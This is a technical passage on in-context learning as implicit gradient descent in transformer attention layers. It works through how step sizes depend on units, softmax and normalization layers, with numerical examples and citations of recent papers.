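Even when A = ηI, the value of η depends on the units of the inputs. The inputs enter the prediction twice, as they did with the embedding, so if we multiply them all by t, we must divide A by t² to keep the prediction the same. Switching from metres to centimetres (t = 100) therefore lowers η by a factor of 10,000. Changing the units of the targets does not change η, because the prediction is in the same units as the targets.

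The value of η also depends on how the loss is defined. Summing the loss instead of averaging it divides η by N, as before, and leaving out the conventional factor of 1/2 doubles the gradient and so halves η.

We can even choose units in which the learning rate is always 1. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures the error of linear attention in terms of keys and values, with the loss ½ Σ_i ‖v_i − W k_i‖². Starting from W = 0, one gradient step with a rate of 1 produces W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ, which is the matrix that linear attention applies to the query. In the scalar example, we can multiply the output matrix and the readout into the values, which become 0.1 and 0.2. Then W = 0.1 · 1 + 0.2 · 2 = 0.5, and the prediction is again 1.5. The values are the regression targets, so the targets now include the factor of 0.05.

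### The fraction of error removed

These choices cancel if we ask how much of the error a step removes. Let D = (1/N) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ be the second-moment matrix of the inputs, which records how large they are in each direction and how their entries vary together. Suppose the targets follow y_i = w* · x_i exactly for some true weight vector w*. (With noisy targets, the same derivation works if w* is a least-squares solution for the prompt.) Then (1/N) Σ_i y_i x_i = D w*, so after the step the model's weight vector is AᵀD w*, and the remaining error is

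w* − AᵀD w* = (I − AᵀD) w*

In a direction where AᵀD has eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies the error by 1 − λ. At λ = 1 the step removes the error, between 1 and 2 it overshoots but still reduces the error, and above 2 it increases the error. AᵀD has the same eigenvalues as AD, so the order and the transpose don't matter here.

In the scalar example, D = (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5 and A = 0.1, so the fraction is 0.25, and the layer covered a quarter of the distance. With η = 0.8 the fraction is 2, so the loss returned to its old value.

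The eigenvalues of AD survive any change of input coordinates. If x becomes Tx for an invertible matrix T, then D becomes TDTᵀ and A must become T^{-T}AT^{-1}, and the product is

(T^{-T}AT^{-1})(TDTᵀ) = T^{-T}(AD)Tᵀ

which has the same eigenvalues as AD. If we sum the loss instead of averaging it, the step matrix shrinks by N and the second-moment matrix grows by N, so the product doesn't change.

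An uneven matrix can reduce the error more evenly than a single learning rate does. On inputs with D = diag(1, 4), the matrix diag(0.8, 0.2) removes 80% of the error in both directions. An ordinary gradient step with η = 0.5 removes half of the error in the first direction. In the second direction the fraction is 2, so the error changes sign and stays the same size.

Unlike A, the fractions depend on the prompt as well as the layer, because D changes from prompt to prompt. The same frozen weights may therefore remove most of the error on one prompt and overshoot on another.

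### The best step size for a training distribution

Training has to choose A in advance for many prompts. Ahn and colleagues calculate the best choice for random regression tasks without noise, in which w* has independent standard normal entries and the inputs are normal with a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues are λ_1 to λ_d. With n examples in each prompt, the best A has the same eigenvectors as the covariance, and its eigenvalue in direction i is

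1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) λ_i + (1/n) Σ_k λ_k )

When all the λ_i are 1, the learning rate is n/(n + d + 1) in every direction, so the best layer takes an ordinary gradient step. For n = 20 and d = 9, the learning rate is 20/30 = 2/3 for a loss averaged over the n examples, or 1/30 for a summed loss.

It may seem odd that the best rate is below 1, since D is the identity on average and a rate of 1 would then remove the whole error. But twenty examples in nine dimensions give a D that is often far from the identity, and a full step overshoots in some directions. We can calculate the cost of this. For a rate of η, the expected squared error of the weight vector after the step is

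d · ( η² (n + d + 1)/n − 2η + 1 )

because the average of D is I and the average of D² is (n + d + 1)/n times I. For n = 20 and d = 9, the error starts at 9 and falls to 4.5 with η = 1, but to 3 with η = 2/3. Setting the derivative to zero gives n/(n + d + 1) again.

The formula also applies to prompts longer than those the layer was trained on. Suppose the layer has the best learning rate for 20 examples and is given 40.

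| Examples | How the layer scales its sum | Rate on the averaged loss | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | either way | 2/3 | 3 |
| 40 | divides by the actual number | 2/3 | 2 |
| 40 | keeps the factor 1/30 | 4/3 | 5 |
| 40 | best possible rate | 4/5 | 1.8 |

A layer that keeps its factor of 1/30 does worse with 40 examples than with 20. In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) study a model that divides by the actual number of examples, but warn that it may still be suboptimal when that number differs much from the one used in training. In this example, though, it is only slightly suboptimal.

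Noise in the targets lowers the best rate further. For standard normal inputs and tasks, Wu and colleagues' formula gives n/(n + d + 1 + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 10, the rate in the example drops from 2/3 to 1/2. A learning rate of this kind reflects the number of examples per prompt, the number of dimensions, and the amount of noise in the targets during training.

When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best A is no longer a multiple of the identity. For n = 20 and two directions with variances 4 and 1, Ahn and colleagues' formula gives step sizes of about 0.22 and 0.77. An average step still removes more of the error in the first direction (about 90%) than in the second (77%), because the fraction removed is the step size times the variance.

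Mahankali and colleagues assume a different distribution of tasks, in which the weights are smaller in the directions where inputs are larger. The best preconditioner is then exactly the inverse of the input covariance. In the two-direction example without noise, the best layer removes on average 20/23, or about 87%, of the error in each direction. The two examples have the same input distribution, so the difference in A comes entirely from the tasks.

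### How the rate can be unique when no weight is

Mahankali and colleagues also give a general formula for η, which they describe as the unique value that makes their construction optimal. They show that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the weight vector the layer predicts with and another vector, ŵ. This ŵ is the answer of ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large weights, and it is the best possible answer for these tasks. Computing it requires inverting a matrix that depends on the prompt, which a linear attention layer can't do. For inputs without a preferred direction, the closest the layer can get is a multiple of s = Σ_i y_i x_i, and the best multiple is

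η = E[ŵ · s] / E[s · s]

where E is the average over prompts. This is the usual formula for fitting one quantity with a multiple of another. Working out the averages for standard normal inputs and tasks gives nd for the numerator and nd(n + d + 1 + σ²) for the denominator, so η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²). Mahankali and colleagues sum the loss, and multiplying by n gives the same rate as the formula of Wu and colleagues.

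The formula contains only averages over the training distribution and no weights. Mahankali and colleagues state that more than one choice of weights minimizes the loss, but that all of them implement the same predictor. In the scalar example, the loss is a parabola in A with a single minimum, and any values of o, v, k and q with the right product reach it. The same holds for matrices. Wu and colleagues prove that the best A is unique by showing that the loss is convex in A, and they note that it is not convex in the original attention weights.

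This uniqueness also depends on the tasks. Mahankali and colleagues show that for many nonlinear target functions, including random neural networks, the best layer still takes one gradient step on linear regression, but possibly with a different η. They suggest this is because the layer's architecture cannot use any more complex structure in the targets.

I think this suggestion should also make us cautious about calling A a learning rate. Every matrix A fits the formula for a preconditioned gradient step, even A = −I, which moves the model away from the targets. A one-layer linear network therefore "does gradient descent" mostly because of its architecture, and training determines the value of A. Wu and colleagues describe the best A as a regularized Newton step. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the loss's curvature, here D^{-1}, and normally uses a step size of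 1. On this description, the entire matrix A is an approximate inverse of D, leaving no separate learning rate.

### A step size in the feed-forward weights

There is a different proposal for where in-context learning happens. In most transformers, a feed-forward network follows each attention layer and processes every position separately. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of a prompt on a block of these two parts equals the effect of a change in the feed-forward weights. Let a_0 be the attention output for the query token alone, let a_n be the output when n context tokens precede it, and let F be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. They define

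ΔF = F (a_n − a_0) a_0ᵀ / ‖a_0‖²

Multiplying out gives (F + ΔF) a_0 = F a_n, so a network with the changed matrix and no prompt has the same output as the original network with the prompt. This holds for any layer that can take a context, including softmax attention. If the block also adds the attention output directly to its result, as in most transformers, the final bias must change as well.

Dherin and colleagues obtain a learning rate by adding the context tokens one at a time. Token i + 1 changes the matrix by F (a_{i+1} − a_i) a_0ᵀ / ‖a_0‖². They write this change as a gradient step with learning rate h = 1/‖a_0‖² on a loss that is linear in the weights and changes with every token.

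The rescalings within the attention layer don't change h, because they leave the layer's output, and therefore a_0, unchanged. But h does change if we double the attention output and halve F, which preserves the block's function as long as the attention output goes directly into F and nowhere else. For example, let a_0 = 2, a_n = 3 and F = 5, all single numbers. Then h = 1/4, ΔF = 2.5, and the changed matrix F + ΔF gives 7.5 · 2 = 15, the same as 5 · 3. After the rescaling, a_0 = 4, a_n = 6 and F = 2.5. The changed matrix still gives 3.75 · 4 = 15, but h is now 1/16. This is the t^{-2} rule for input units, since the attention output is the input of F. This rescaling is not available when the block also adds the attention output directly to its result, because doubling the output then changes the function.

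A more serious problem is that the loss is defined only by the update. In regression, the squared error is given first, and the step size follows from it. Here one can write any sequence of weight matrices as gradient steps with any learning rate, by choosing for each step a linear loss whose gradient is the required change divided by that rate. Moving 1/‖a_0‖² into the loss would make h equal to 1 without changing anything else. Dherin and colleagues describe a second sequence of updates that gives the same final output, with a rate that varies from token to token, and they note that it generally can't be written as gradient steps.

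Unlike η, the rate h also changes with the query. A model that learns from examples takes the same step whatever the query is. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction with W_0 = 0, the query alone produces no attention output, so a_0 is zero and h is undefined, although η is well defined.

Dherin and colleagues tested their identity on a one-block transformer trained on linear regression. Predictions with the prompt and with the changed weights gave nearly identical losses. Since the identity is exact, this mainly confirms that the calculation was right. They also compared the implicit updates with real fine-tuning of the same weight matrix, one example at a time, and both reduced the test loss similarly. They set the fine-tuning learning rate to 0.01 by hand, so the comparison does not test whether 1/‖a_0‖² is the rate at which the model learns.

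## Does softmax stop the scale from moving between the query–key and value–output products?

Multiplying U by s and dividing M by s doesn't change the layer's function in linear attention, but it does with softmax, because the scale of M controls how sharply the layer concentrates on the examples with the highest scores. In the scalar example, the scores are 3 and 6, and softmax turns them into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. If we halve M, the scores become 1.5 and 3, and the weights become about 0.18 and 0.82. A very small M makes the weights almost equal.

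No single rescaling of U can undo the effect of halving the scores on every prompt. Suppose the values are the targets, 2 and 4. The original layer outputs 3.905, and the layer with half the scores outputs 3.635. Multiplying U by 1.074 would correct the output for this prompt. But if both targets were 2, both layers would already output 2, because the attention weights add up to 1, and the same factor would make their outputs differ.

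Prompts that repeat a single token vector e reveal U directly, because a softmax head averages identical values and outputs Ue, whatever M is. In linear attention, N copies of e would give N(eᵀMe)Ue, which also depends on the scale of M.

With softmax, the weights inside each product can still change in ways that leave the product the same. If there is no rotary encoding, softmax also lets the key bias change without affecting the layer's output, because the bias adds the same number to all of a query's scores and softmax depends only on the differences between them.

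### What the function determines in a stack of softmax layers

Konda extends this result to stacks of any depth. Each layer has one head and no mask, so every token attends to itself and all the others. The stack has no normalization layers. It also has no skip connections, so each layer's output replaces the tokens instead of being added to them.

Konda describes such a stack with one combined value map L and one effective score matrix per layer. For two layers with output–value products U₁ and U₂ and query–key products A₁ and A₂, these are

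L = U₂U₁, M₁ = A₁, M₂ = U₁ᵀA₂U₁

M₂ is the second layer's query–key product, rewritten so that it acts on the original inputs. Konda proves that with softmax, the input-output function determines L and all the effective score matrices exactly. This holds when L is not zero and no score matrix before the last is antisymmetric (equal to minus its own transpose, as the zero matrix is). Almost all weight settings meet these conditions. Henry and colleagues had conjectured the result, and Konda's proof also covers many other functions that could replace the exponential in softmax.

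The theorem also applies to a single layer with a skip connection, since the input token can be subtracted from the output. For deeper stacks, Konda leaves skip connections, masks and multiple heads to future work. The theorem also doesn't determine each layer's own products, so scale can still move between layers. For example, doubling U₁, halving U₂ and dividing A₂ by 4 leaves L and M₂ unchanged.

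The proof begins with prompts whose tokens all equal some vector m. Every layer returns its tokens' average, so the stack outputs Lm, which reveals L. Konda then pulls the tokens slightly apart. For two tokens m + εz and m − εz, one softmax layer with identity values produces outputs with

- average: m + ε²(mᵀMz)z + …
- half-difference: ε³(zᵀMz)z + …

With m = z = 1, M = 2 and ε = 0.1, the tokens are 1.1 and 0.9. The layer turns them into about 1.0217 and 1.0178. Their average rises by about 0.02, which is ε² times M, so one can recover M from the rise. Their half-difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.0019. A second layer with M₂ = 2 would therefore receive two nearly equal tokens and move their average by only 0.0000075.

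Each further layer first affects the average at a power of ε three times that of the previous layer, so the first four layers enter at powers 2, 6, 18 and 54. The proof relies on this separation because, once the earlier layers are known, one can compute their contribution exactly and subtract it, and the largest remaining term comes from the next layer.

### How weakly the deeper scores show

The same separation makes the deeper scores very hard to measure. Konda considers scaling all the query and key matrices by a common factor t. As t shrinks, the outputs' response to small changes in the query and key weights falls in proportion to t for the first layer, t⁵ for the second and t¹⁷ for the third. Halving t therefore divides the third-layer response by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000.

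Konda tested this effect numerically on a three-layer softmax stack whose weights can vary in 96 independent directions. Changing the weights along 44 of these leaves the function unchanged, so the function determines the other 52. At small t, standard double-precision arithmetic with a cutoff at one ten-billionth of the strongest response detected only 40 of the 52. The missing 12 belong to the third layer and appeared as positive values only when Konda calculated with 120 digits.

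Noise has a similar effect. In another test, Konda estimated one number in the queries and keys of a network's last layer from one noisy output, assuming everything else about the network was known. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ led to a typical error of 0.5%. With a thousand times more noise, still less than a millionth, the error was 131%.

If a score matrix is exactly zero, its layer replaces every token with the average of the tokens. The later layers then receive identical tokens, so their score matrices don't affect the function.

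Ordinary transformers may not lose sensitivity this fast, because a skip connection carries the differences between tokens past each layer. Konda leaves open how common such weak sensitivity is in trained networks.

### Small scores nearly restore the freedom

Even within one layer, the exchange between M and U becomes almost exact when the scores are small. The following expansion goes to higher orders than the approximations in the papers. Let a head have scores a·s_i and values c·v_i, where a and c are the two scales. For small a, the weight on example i is about (1 + a(s_i − s̄))/N, where s̄ is the average of the s_i. Softmax subtracts this average when it divides by the total. Carrying the expansion further gives the output

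c [ mean(v) + a · cov(v, s) + (a²/2) T₃ + (a³/6) T₄ + … ]

The covariance cov(v, s) is the average of (v_i − v̄)(s_i − s̄). T₃ is the average of (v_i − v̄)(s_i − s̄)². T₄ is the average of (v_i − v̄)(s_i − s̄)³ minus three times the covariance times the variance of the scores.

The covariance term is the gradient step. With targets as values and s_i = x_i · x, it equals

ac · (1/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i − x̄) · x

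which is a step from zero with learning rate ac, on inputs from which the prompt's average input x̄ has been removed. As in linear attention, the two scales enter this term only through their product. The first term, c · mean(v), depends on c alone, so a single head's output reveals c unless the values average to zero.

Now add a second head with scores −a·s_i and values −c·v_i. The terms with even powers of a cancel, including the mean, and the others double:

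2ac [ cov(v, s) + (a²/6) T₄ + … ]

The learning rate is now 2ac, and the first term that depends on a and c separately is proportional to ca³. If we hold ac fixed, this term is proportional to a², so it shrinks as a gets smaller.

In the scalar example, the two targets are 2 and 4, with s equal to 3 and 6 respectively. The exact output is c(3 + tanh(1.5a)) for one head and 2c · tanh(1.5a) for the pair. All the rows below have ac = 0.1.

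| a | c | One head | Two heads of opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.391 | 0.1810 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.149 | 0.2978 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 6.150 | 0.2994 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 30.150 | 0.3000 |

The covariance is 1.5, so the gradient step alone would give 0.2 · 1.5 = 0.3. At a = 0.1, the pair's output is within 1% of this, and halving a while doubling c changes it by only 0.0017. The same change nearly doubles the single head's output, because that output has a mean term that grows with c.

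Long prompts can also restore the freedom to move the scale between the two products in a single head. If the inputs are normally distributed around zero and the targets are linear in them, T₃, T₄ and all later terms tend to zero as the number of examples grows, and so does the mean. In that limit, for any fixed a, the output depends only on ac. In this setting, the randomness of a finite prompt is what makes the output depend on a and c separately.

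### Softmax layers trained on regression

Von Oswald and colleagues trained softmax layers on the same kind of regression tasks as their linear layers. A softmax layer with one head could not match the loss of a gradient step, even after they tuned the training. They attributed this to the constant 1 in the approximation e^s ≈ 1 + s, which adds an unwanted offset, and argued that a second head could subtract it. With two heads, the loss came much closer to that of a gradient step but did not match it.

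They also inspected the weights of the two-head layer. For each head, they multiplied M by the last diagonal entry of U, which combines the two scales in the same way as ac. The two resulting matrices were only roughly diagonal, but their off-diagonal entries had opposite signs and nearly cancelled when the matrices were added. The sum therefore resembled the gradient-descent construction much more closely than either head did.

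He, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied such layers in more detail in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, where the prompts in the main experiments each had 40 examples with five input entries and target noise of variance 0.1. Starting from random weights, every head developed the same pattern. The part of M that acts on the inputs became a multiple of the identity, and the part of U that affects the prediction shrank to a single entry, which multiplies the target. Two numbers therefore describe each head: its score scale a and its value scale c.

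In every active head, a and c had the same sign. Layers with two or more heads contained both positive and negative heads, all with nearly the same magnitude of a, and their value scales summed to about zero. Under these conditions, the mean and the other even terms cancel. In one four-head layer, one positive head balanced two negative ones, and the fourth head had weights near zero. The total positive and negative value scales matched those of the two-head layer, and so did the predictions.

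He and colleagues found a of about 0.13 and c of about 3.5 in the two-head layer, compared with 0.52 and 1.42 for a single head. The two heads therefore stay close to the small-score regime and together approximate a gradient step on centred inputs, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. The single head takes a weighted average that favours examples similar to the query, and its prediction error is higher.

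For the pair, they derive a learning rate of

2ac ≈ 1 / (1 + (1 + σ²) d/n)

where n is the number of examples, d the number of input entries and σ² the noise variance. For their data this is 0.879, and the trained weights give 0.887. The formula for linear attention in the previous section, adjusted for the smaller task weights used here, gives 0.860. Softmax has changed the best learning rate very little.

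When the input entries were correlated, a more general matrix, with opposite signs in the two heads, replaced the multiple of the identity. Together, the two heads then take an approximate preconditioned step.

In a frozen linear layer, the step size grows with the number of examples, but softmax prevents this because its attention weights always add up to 1. He and colleagues trained both kinds of layer on prompts with 40 examples and tested them on prompts with 10 to 100. The softmax layers' error kept falling as the prompts grew, but the linear layer's error began to rise beyond 40 examples.

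### Why training fixes the product better than its factors

He and colleagues derive an approximate training loss that shows what determines a and c separately. For a single head it is

σ² + (1 − ac)² + ((1 + σ²)/n) c² e^{da²}

The middle term depends only on the product ac. The last term comes from the randomness of a finite prompt and disappears as n grows. If we hold ac fixed, a small a requires a large c, which amplifies chance variation in the average target, while a large a puts most of the weight on a few examples. The best compromise is a = 1/√d, or 0.447 for five input entries, with c = 1.63. The trained values, a = 0.52 and c = 1.42, each differ from these values by more than 10%, but their product is 0.74, close to the predicted 0.73.

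For two opposite heads, the average target cancels, so a large c no longer has this cost. Writing η = 2ac, the loss becomes

σ² + (1 − η)² + ((1 + σ²)/n) η² sinh(da²)/a²

With η fixed, the loss keeps falling as a shrinks and c grows, but it levels off very quickly. Halving the trained a and doubling c would lower the loss by about 0.0001, from roughly 0.221. Doubling c without changing a would raise it to about 1.13. He et al. describe this shape as a river valley, with steep walls and a nearly flat floor. They report that the exact value of a depends on training choices such as the learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

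They also replaced the exponential in softmax with other functions f, still dividing by the total. If f(x) is approximately 1 + Kx near zero, the small-score learning rate is 2Kac. These are some of the values they found for two heads:

| f(x) | a | c | 2Kac |
|---|---|---|---|
| eˣ | 0.1267 | 3.5006 | 0.887 |
| 1 + tanh x | 0.1504 | 3.3362 | 1.004 |
| 1 + 0.5x | 0.3677 | 2.3963 | 0.881 |
| 1 + x | 0.1979 | 2.2221 | 0.879 |
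| (1 + x)² | 0.1452 | 1.7448 | 1.013 |

The layers with the functions 1 + 0.5x and 1 + x can represent exactly the same predictors, because the factor of 0.5 only rescales the scores. After training, however, their effective score scales were 0.184 and 0.198, a difference of about 8%, while their learning rates differed by only 0.2%.

He and colleagues regard all the learning rates as close to 1 and conclude that the layers learned the same predictor. The values fall into two groups, near 0.88 and near 1.01, but much of this gap comes from the small-score formula. With the function (1 + x)² and many normally distributed inputs, the total that the layer divides by grows by a factor of 1 + a²‖x‖², where x here is the query. This factor is about 1.1 for a query of typical length, which lowers the actual step from 1.01 to about 0.92. The function 1 + tanh x flattens away from zero, which also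 makes the actual step smaller than the formula gives.

### Identifiable in principle, measurable in practice

Konda's theorem does not cover these two-head layers, and the first step of its proof would fail for them. On a prompt of identical tokens, opposite heads cancel, so the output shows only that U₁ + U₂ is zero. But in the scalar example, the function still determines both scales, because 2c · tanh(1.5a) has a different shape for every pair of positive a and c.

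Halving a and doubling c in He and colleagues' trained layer changes its average loss on ordinary prompts by 0.0001. The squared error on a single prompt varies by about 0.3, so it would take about ten million independent prompts to bring the sampling error down to that difference. Someone who can read the predictions to many digits needs only a few prompts to tell the two layers apart.

Unusual prompts make the difference obvious. In the scalar example, raising the query from 3 to 300 multiplies all the scores by 100. The hyperbolic tangent is then practically 1, so the pair outputs 2c. The layers with a = 0.1 and a = 0.05 predicted 0.2978 and 0.2994 for the original query, but now predict 2 and 4. This test fails if the network normalizes its tokens before the attention layer, because the query's original length then doesn't affect the scores.

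## What do normalization layers do to the step size?

Practical transformers rescale their token vectors at several points, which keeps the numbers in a range where training is stable. One common method is LayerNorm. For entry k of a token e, it computes

LayerNorm(e)_k = g_k (e_k − ē) / √(Var(e) + ε) + b_k

where ē and Var(e) are the average and the variance of that token's own entries. The gain g_k and the offset b_k are trainable, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, a simpler version, leaves out the subtraction and the offset:

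RMSNorm(e)_k = g_k e_k / √(mean(e²) + ε)

RMSNorm divides the token by its root mean square, r. For (3, 4), the mean square is 12.5 and r is about 3.54, so RMSNorm with a gain of 1 returns (0.85, 1.13). It returns the same vector for (6, 8). *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, ignoring the gain and ε, the squared length of the output equals the number of entries.

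*Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) notes that the original transformer used LayerNorm, while Meta's Llama models use RMSNorm. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) also lists Alibaba's Qwen3 as using RMSNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm applied to a token after subtracting its average, plus the offset. The derivations below don't come from a paper. They use RMSNorm with a gain of 1 and ε = 0 unless stated otherwise, because LayerNorm would remove almost all the information in the two-entry tokens of the scalar example. For instance, it turns both (3, 4) and (1, 200) into (−1, 1).

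### Normalization before the attention layer

In a pre-norm transformer, each block takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input and adds its output to the unnormalized stream. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) describes this as the common design in large language models.

The gain g of a pre-norm layer acts just before W_Q, W_K and W_V. If n_j is token j divided by its root mean square, the token's query is W_Q diag(g) n_j. We can therefore replace W_Q with W_Q diag(g), do the same for W_K and W_V, and set the gain to 1 without changing any output. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) simplifies models this way before merging them, and also moves LayerNorm's offset into the biases of the next layer.

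The step size can therefore also sit in the gain. In linear attention, the gains multiply the entry A_ab of the step matrix by g_y · g_a · g_b, where g_y is the gain of the target entry and g_a and g_b are the gains of input entries a and b. Doubling every gain makes the step eight times as large, and dividing W_O by eight undoes this. Doubling the gain of one input entry quadruples that entry's own step size, so unequal gains act as a preconditioner.

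Normalization removes some of the embedding's influence on the step size. Without it, multiplying inputs and targets by a common factor t makes the update t³ times as large. Pre-norm cancels that factor in the tokens before they reach the attention layer.

The exchanges of scale within a head remain exact. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that pre-norm acts on the residual stream, not on the paired matrices, so doubling W_Q and halving W_K still leaves the layer's output unchanged, as does doubling W_V and halving W_O. In linear attention, scale can still move between M and U, because pre-norm changes only the layer's input.

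### A separate step size for each example

Pre-norm does, however, break the exact match with gradient descent. Take von Oswald and colleagues' weights with W_0 = 0. Let r_i be the root mean square of the example token (x_i, y_i), and r_q that of the query token (x, 0). The value is now proportional to y_i/r_i, the key is x_i/r_i and the query is x/r_q, so the prediction becomes

ŷ = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x) / (r_i² r_q)

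Example i counts with a weight of 1/r_i², and the query contributes another factor, 1/r_q. In the scalar example with η = 0.1 and the query 3, r_q is 2.12, and the two example tokens compare as follows:

| Quantity | Token (1, 2) | Token (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square r_i | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| Contribution without normalization | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Contribution with normalization | 0.057 | 0.057 |
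| Step size for this example, η/(r_i² r_q) | 0.0189 | 0.0047 |

The second token is twice the first, so normalization makes them identical and they contribute equally. The prediction drops from 1.5 to 0.113. Making W_O about 13.3 times as large would restore the prediction to 1.5 for this prompt.

With more than one input entry, even a rate chosen for each prompt may not reproduce the gradient step. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), and the examples are the input (1, 0) with target 1 and the input (0, 2) with target 2. From zero, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 4). The squared root mean squares of the two tokens are 2/3 and 8/3, so the normalized layer moves them in the direction (1, 1). No single learning rate turns one direction into the other. (The normalized layer happens to have the better direction here, because it points straight at the true weights.)

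The query's factor, r_q, causes a more basic problem. Doubling the query x also doubles r_q, so x/r_q stays the same. The layer therefore gives the same prediction for queries of 3 and 300, although a linear function's answer should be 100 times as large for 300.

A constant entry in every token can approximately fix both problems. If we add an entry of 100 to each token in the scalar example, the squared root mean squares of the two examples become 3,335 and 3,340, and their weights differ by only 0.15%. The query's size now barely affects r_q. But the normalized inputs and targets are tiny, so W_O must be about 193,000 times as large to bring the prediction back to 1.5. The constant ε has the same effect when the tokens' mean squares are far below ε, because the layer then divides every token by nearly the same number, √ε.

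Wide tokens also reduce the differences between examples. The squared length of a vector with ten independent standard normal entries typically varies by about 45% of its average, but with 1,000 entries it varies by only about 4.5%. Examples could still differ widely if the target were large enough to account for most of its token's squared length.

### Regression layers trained with LayerNorm

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues tested LayerNorm on the input tokens of a single linear attention layer and, separately, only between two linear layers. Neither model matched the loss of gradient descent with a tuned learning rate and one step per layer. The models they produced for each prompt were still reasonably similar to those of gradient descent, but less so than without LayerNorm. Extra heads did not help substantially.

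They attributed the loss in performance to the averaging in LayerNorm, which discards information about inputs and targets. A token with ten inputs and one target has eleven degrees of freedom, and LayerNorm removes two of them, the average and the length. The weights 1/r_i² and the factor 1/r_q are a second reason for the loss, because they change the step even when all the directions are correct.

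On inputs much larger than those in training, the networks with LayerNorm did better than gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues speculated that LayerNorm acts as a form of data normalization. The arithmetic for a single normalized layer supports this but makes the advantage look less impressive. Multiplying all inputs and targets by 10 multiplies the right answer by 10 but an unnormalized layer's prediction by 1,000. In the scalar example with RMSNorm, the right answer after this scaling is 60, the unnormalized layer predicts 1,500, and the normalized layer still predicts 0.113. The normalized layer's error is smaller only because it hardly takes a step.

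### Normalized queries and keys

Query-key normalization rescales the queries and keys. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes a form in which each head divides its query and key by their root mean squares, then multiplies the query by a gain vector g_q and the key by a gain vector g_k. The score is the dot product of the resulting query and key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each.

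Doubling W_Q now leaves every score unchanged, with no compensating change to other weights. Zhao and colleagues describe this kind of rescaling, which leaves the output unchanged, for batch normalization, where each feature is standardized across a batch of inputs. They say that other normalization layers often allow similar rescalings. Because doubling W_Q doubles M but not the scores, M no longer determines the score scale. In such a model, correcting a trained layer by the average diagonal entry of M, as von Oswald and colleagues did, would therefore give an arbitrary number.

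Normalization also restricts how the matrix G can mix the query entries without changing the layer's output. If the gains are uniform, the matrices have full rank and there is no rotary encoding, G must preserve angles. For a head with 64 entries, this reduces the 4,096 ways to change the weights to 2,016 independent rotations, plus separate scale factors for W_Q and W_K.

The score scale now depends on the entrywise product of g_q and g_k, so it can shift from one gain to the other without changing the scores. With 64 entries and gains of 1, all scores lie between −8 and 8. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) starts both gains at 2, which widens the range to between −32 and 32, and training can raise the gains further. In linear attention, doubling g_q and halving W_O preserves the function, but softmax prevents this exchange, as it did for M and U.

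In both designs, all the heads in a layer share the same two gain vectors, so raising g_q for one head raises it for all of them. A single head can get larger scores only by using entries with larger gains. Heads of opposite sign, like those He and colleagues found, are still possible because flipping the sign of W_Q flips the sign of the normalized query.

For regression, normalizing the queries and keys replaces the dot product x_i · x with the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. Each example is then weighted by 1/‖x_i‖ instead of 1/r_i², because its target keeps its original size. In the scalar example, every positive input becomes 1, so the prediction is 0.05 · (2 + 4) = 0.3 for any positive query.

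Language models may also lose useful information when normalization removes these lengths. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) argues that a query's length controls how selectively a token reads from its context, and a key's length controls how strongly other tokens attend to it. The paper proposes a replacement, QK-MAP, that encodes length in patterns of fixed size, and reports lower training and validation loss for models with 190 million to 7 billion parameters. These results suggest that the lost information is useful, but they come from the developers of the replacement.

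### Normalized attention outputs

Some attention layers normalize their output. *Ghost in the Kernel* describes linear attention that does this with RMSNorm, because dividing by the sum of the scores, as softmax does, had made training less stable. If RMSNorm comes before W_O, the scale of W_V doesn't affect the normalized output. In linear attention, the scales of W_Q and W_K don't either, because they multiply the same sum. The size of the update then depends on W_O and the gain. If RMSNorm comes after W_O, the size depends only on the gain.

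In von Oswald and colleagues' construction with one target, RMSNorm removes nearly all the information in the step. In the scalar example, it turns the layer's sum, (0, −30), into (0, −1.41), and it would give the same result for (0, −0.3). The layer therefore moves the prediction up or down by a fixed amount, however large the error is.

Normalizing a vector with several active entries removes its length but keeps its direction. Normalized gradient descent does this to the gradient before each step, so the learning rate is the distance moved, and steps don't get shorter as the gradient shrinks, as they do in ordinary gradient descent. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) constructs softmax transformers that learn two-class classification in this way. The construction already divides the gradient by a normalizing term, and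 adding an RMSNorm-style layer turns that term into the gradient's length.

Normalization can also compute a step size from the prompt. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) does this for a line with a slope and an intercept. Let V be the variance of the prompt's inputs and C their covariance with the targets. The least-squares slope is C/V, which is also the result of one gradient step from zero on centred data with a learning rate of 1/V. Linear attention can compute V and C by multiplying and adding, but it cannot divide by V.

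LayerNorm supplies the division. The first layer subtracts the averages of the inputs and targets. For a query whose centred input is Δx, one head of the second layer computes V and the other computes C Δx. Together they write

(V, CΔx/(√2 K), −CΔx/(√2 K), −V)

where K is a large constant. These entries average zero, and because K is large, their standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2. Dividing by it gives

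(√2, (C/V)Δx/K, −(C/V)Δx/K, −√2)

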